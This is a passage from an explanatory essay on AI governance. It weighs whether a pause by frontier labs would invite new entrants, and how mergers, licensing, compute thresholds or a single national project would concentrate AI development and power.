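If entering the race cost a tenth of the prize, an investor would break even once the pause had delayed the leaders by about nine months. This result depends on contest sensitivity, meaning how much the market rewards speed. At the much lower sensitivity implied by Gan's 25% danger case, the newcomer would have a 21% chance of winning without any pause, so a pause would hardly affect its decision to enter.

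The companies that reached the frontier entered for reasons other than a rival's pause. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they feared that Google, which had bought DeepMind, would dominate AI. In 2021 a group of employees left OpenAI to found Anthropic after disagreements over safety and the company's direction. In March 2023 Musk founded xAI, now SpaceXAI, and signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in large training runs, but Felstead notes that no lab paused.

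In all three cases the founders distrusted the existing leaders. Leaders who are reckless, or seem to be, can therefore prompt new frontier developers to form, just as restrained leaders can. Leaders whom people trusted to be careful might face fewer challengers motivated by distrust, although the field would still attract investors who only wanted the rewards.

Google's early chatbots are closer to a test of what happens when a leader withholds a model. Partly because of safety concerns, Google declined to release a chatbot that two of its engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had helped build. They left in 2021 and founded Character.AI. OpenAI then won the mass market with ChatGPT in late 2022. Google also had commercial reasons for caution, but the case shows that people who build a withheld product can take their knowledge elsewhere. Google recovered, and in 2024 it licensed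 Character.AI's technology and hired both men back.

Entry is far more expensive than it was in 2021, when Anthropic's first funding round raised $124 million. Renting as much computing power as the smallest of the five large American developers was using in December 2025 would cost about $11 billion a year, assuming a price of $2 per chip per hour. A newcomer could start with less computing power, but it would need close to that much to compete for long.

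Cheaper training methods lower the barrier to entry without removing it. The *Bryant et al v Microsoft Corporation complaint* (2025), filed by ChatGPT users over Microsoft's cloud contract with OpenAI, alleges that DeepSeek's success made computing power less of a barrier but didn't eliminate it. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that a judge later dismissed the antitrust claim in what appears to be the same case, so no court has endorsed the allegation.

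The most likely entrants during a long pause are therefore governments and companies that already own large numbers of chips, such as Amazon and Microsoft. A pause could also help other newcomers, because the companies that rent research chips to OpenAI and Anthropic would look for new customers and might have to lower their prices. A pause of a few weeks would end before a newcomer could make much use of those chips, but one lasting several years would need rules that also applied to later entrants.

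### Ways to keep the field small

Mergers are the most direct way to reduce the number of developers, but antitrust law is again an obstacle. The US merger guidelines of 2023 presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the Herfindahl–Hirschman index by more than 100, to a level above 1,800. The index is the sum of the squares of firms' percentage shares. Dividing 10,000 by it gives the effective number of firms, so 1,800 corresponds to 5.6 equal firms. Measured by shares of computing power, the five large American developers have an index of about 2,200. A merger of the two smallest, Meta and SpaceXAI, would add about 330 and cut the effective number from 4.5 to 3.9. A court would probably use shares of sales instead, but any merger among the five would invite a challenge. It would also achieve little, since in most of the race models incentives change only slightly between five developers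 and four.

Licensing would let a regulator decide who may train the most powerful models. Altman proposed an agency with this power to the US Senate in 2023. The regulator could keep out an unusually reckless newcomer, probably the most dangerous kind, and revoke the licence of a developer that broke the rules. Licensing doesn't have to limit the number of developers, but small ones would find its conditions hardest to afford, and incumbents would have the most influence over what those conditions were.

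A *compute threshold* applies special rules to any model whose training uses more than a set number of calculations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties rather than a ban. If Epoch AI's estimates are right, GPT-5 is far above that line, while Kimi K2.5, which is almost as capable, falls below it. As training becomes more efficient, a fixed threshold misses increasingly capable models. Lowering it every year would catch them, but would also subject universities and small companies to the rules.

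A single national project would concentrate development the most. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, examined this option in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* Merging all the Western projects would end the race between them, but Forethought finds the effect on the race with China unclear. The West might gain a larger lead and so have more time for safety, or China might respond by speeding up. The effect on theft is also uncertain, because a government could guard one project more closely but spies would have a more valuable target.

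Forethought is more confident that a single project would concentrate power. The project would have no Western competitor, and its leaders and the officials overseeing them could control AI far stronger than anyone else's. People outside it would probably have less access to advanced systems. Forethought tentatively opposes centralisation, mainly for this reason.

### Who controls a small field

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, raised a similar concern about Amodei's plan for agreed limits. Huamani and Chan report that he objected that a few powerful labs in one country would set standards and speed limits for everyone. He thought "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver" should not write the rules for such a consequential technology.

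Gomez competes with these labs, but his objection doesn't depend on their acting in bad faith. People in other countries would live with the consequences of the limits without any say in them. Amodei's defenders can reply that he also asked governments to take part, and that waiting for every country to agree could mean having no limits.

Defenders of a slowdown also have a good answer to the charge that it protects incumbents. If the leaders only limit their own speed, followers such as Cohere gain on them. The leaders protect their position when they combine that limit with licences, mergers or exclusive access to chips, which keep followers from using the time to catch up. The charge is therefore stronger against a package of regulation and exemption than against a pause alone. It is weaker if the regulation places its heaviest duties on the leaders.

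The objection that concentration invites abuse of power is harder to answer. A few firms that no longer feared competition could raise prices, cut off customers or put pressure on governments, and a state project could use its AI against political opponents. Defenders of a small field point to outside evaluators and public oversight, but Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told Huamani and Chan that audits would remain voluntary and under company control until the companies settled their commitments and made them public. A single state project would need checks from courts and legislators who understood what it was doing.

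With fewer developers, one mistake is also more likely to affect everyone. Suppose each developer independently has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous flaw in its approach.

| Developers | Chance that at least one misses a flaw | Chance that all of them do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 4% |
| 3 | 49% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 67% | 0.03% |

A single developer is safest if one flawed system is enough to cause a catastrophe, because the middle column then matters most. But if people can use a sound system to help contain a flawed one, the last column matters more and several developers are safer. Variety helps less than the table suggests, because developers use similar methods, hire from each other and sometimes train on each other's outputs.

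Defenders of joint restraint can support it without wanting fewer developers. A law requiring every developer above some level of capability to pause would also bind newcomers, and the developers would still be competitors afterwards. But everyone would depend on one government's judgement, and in 2026 the US government has mostly opposed limits on the speed of AI development. Sandra Wachter, of the Oxford Internet Institute, considers coordination between companies and governments across countries "highly unrealistic" for now. She suggests that individual governments hold companies responsible for the risks they create and restrict the electricity and water their data centres use, which would not require agreement among developers.
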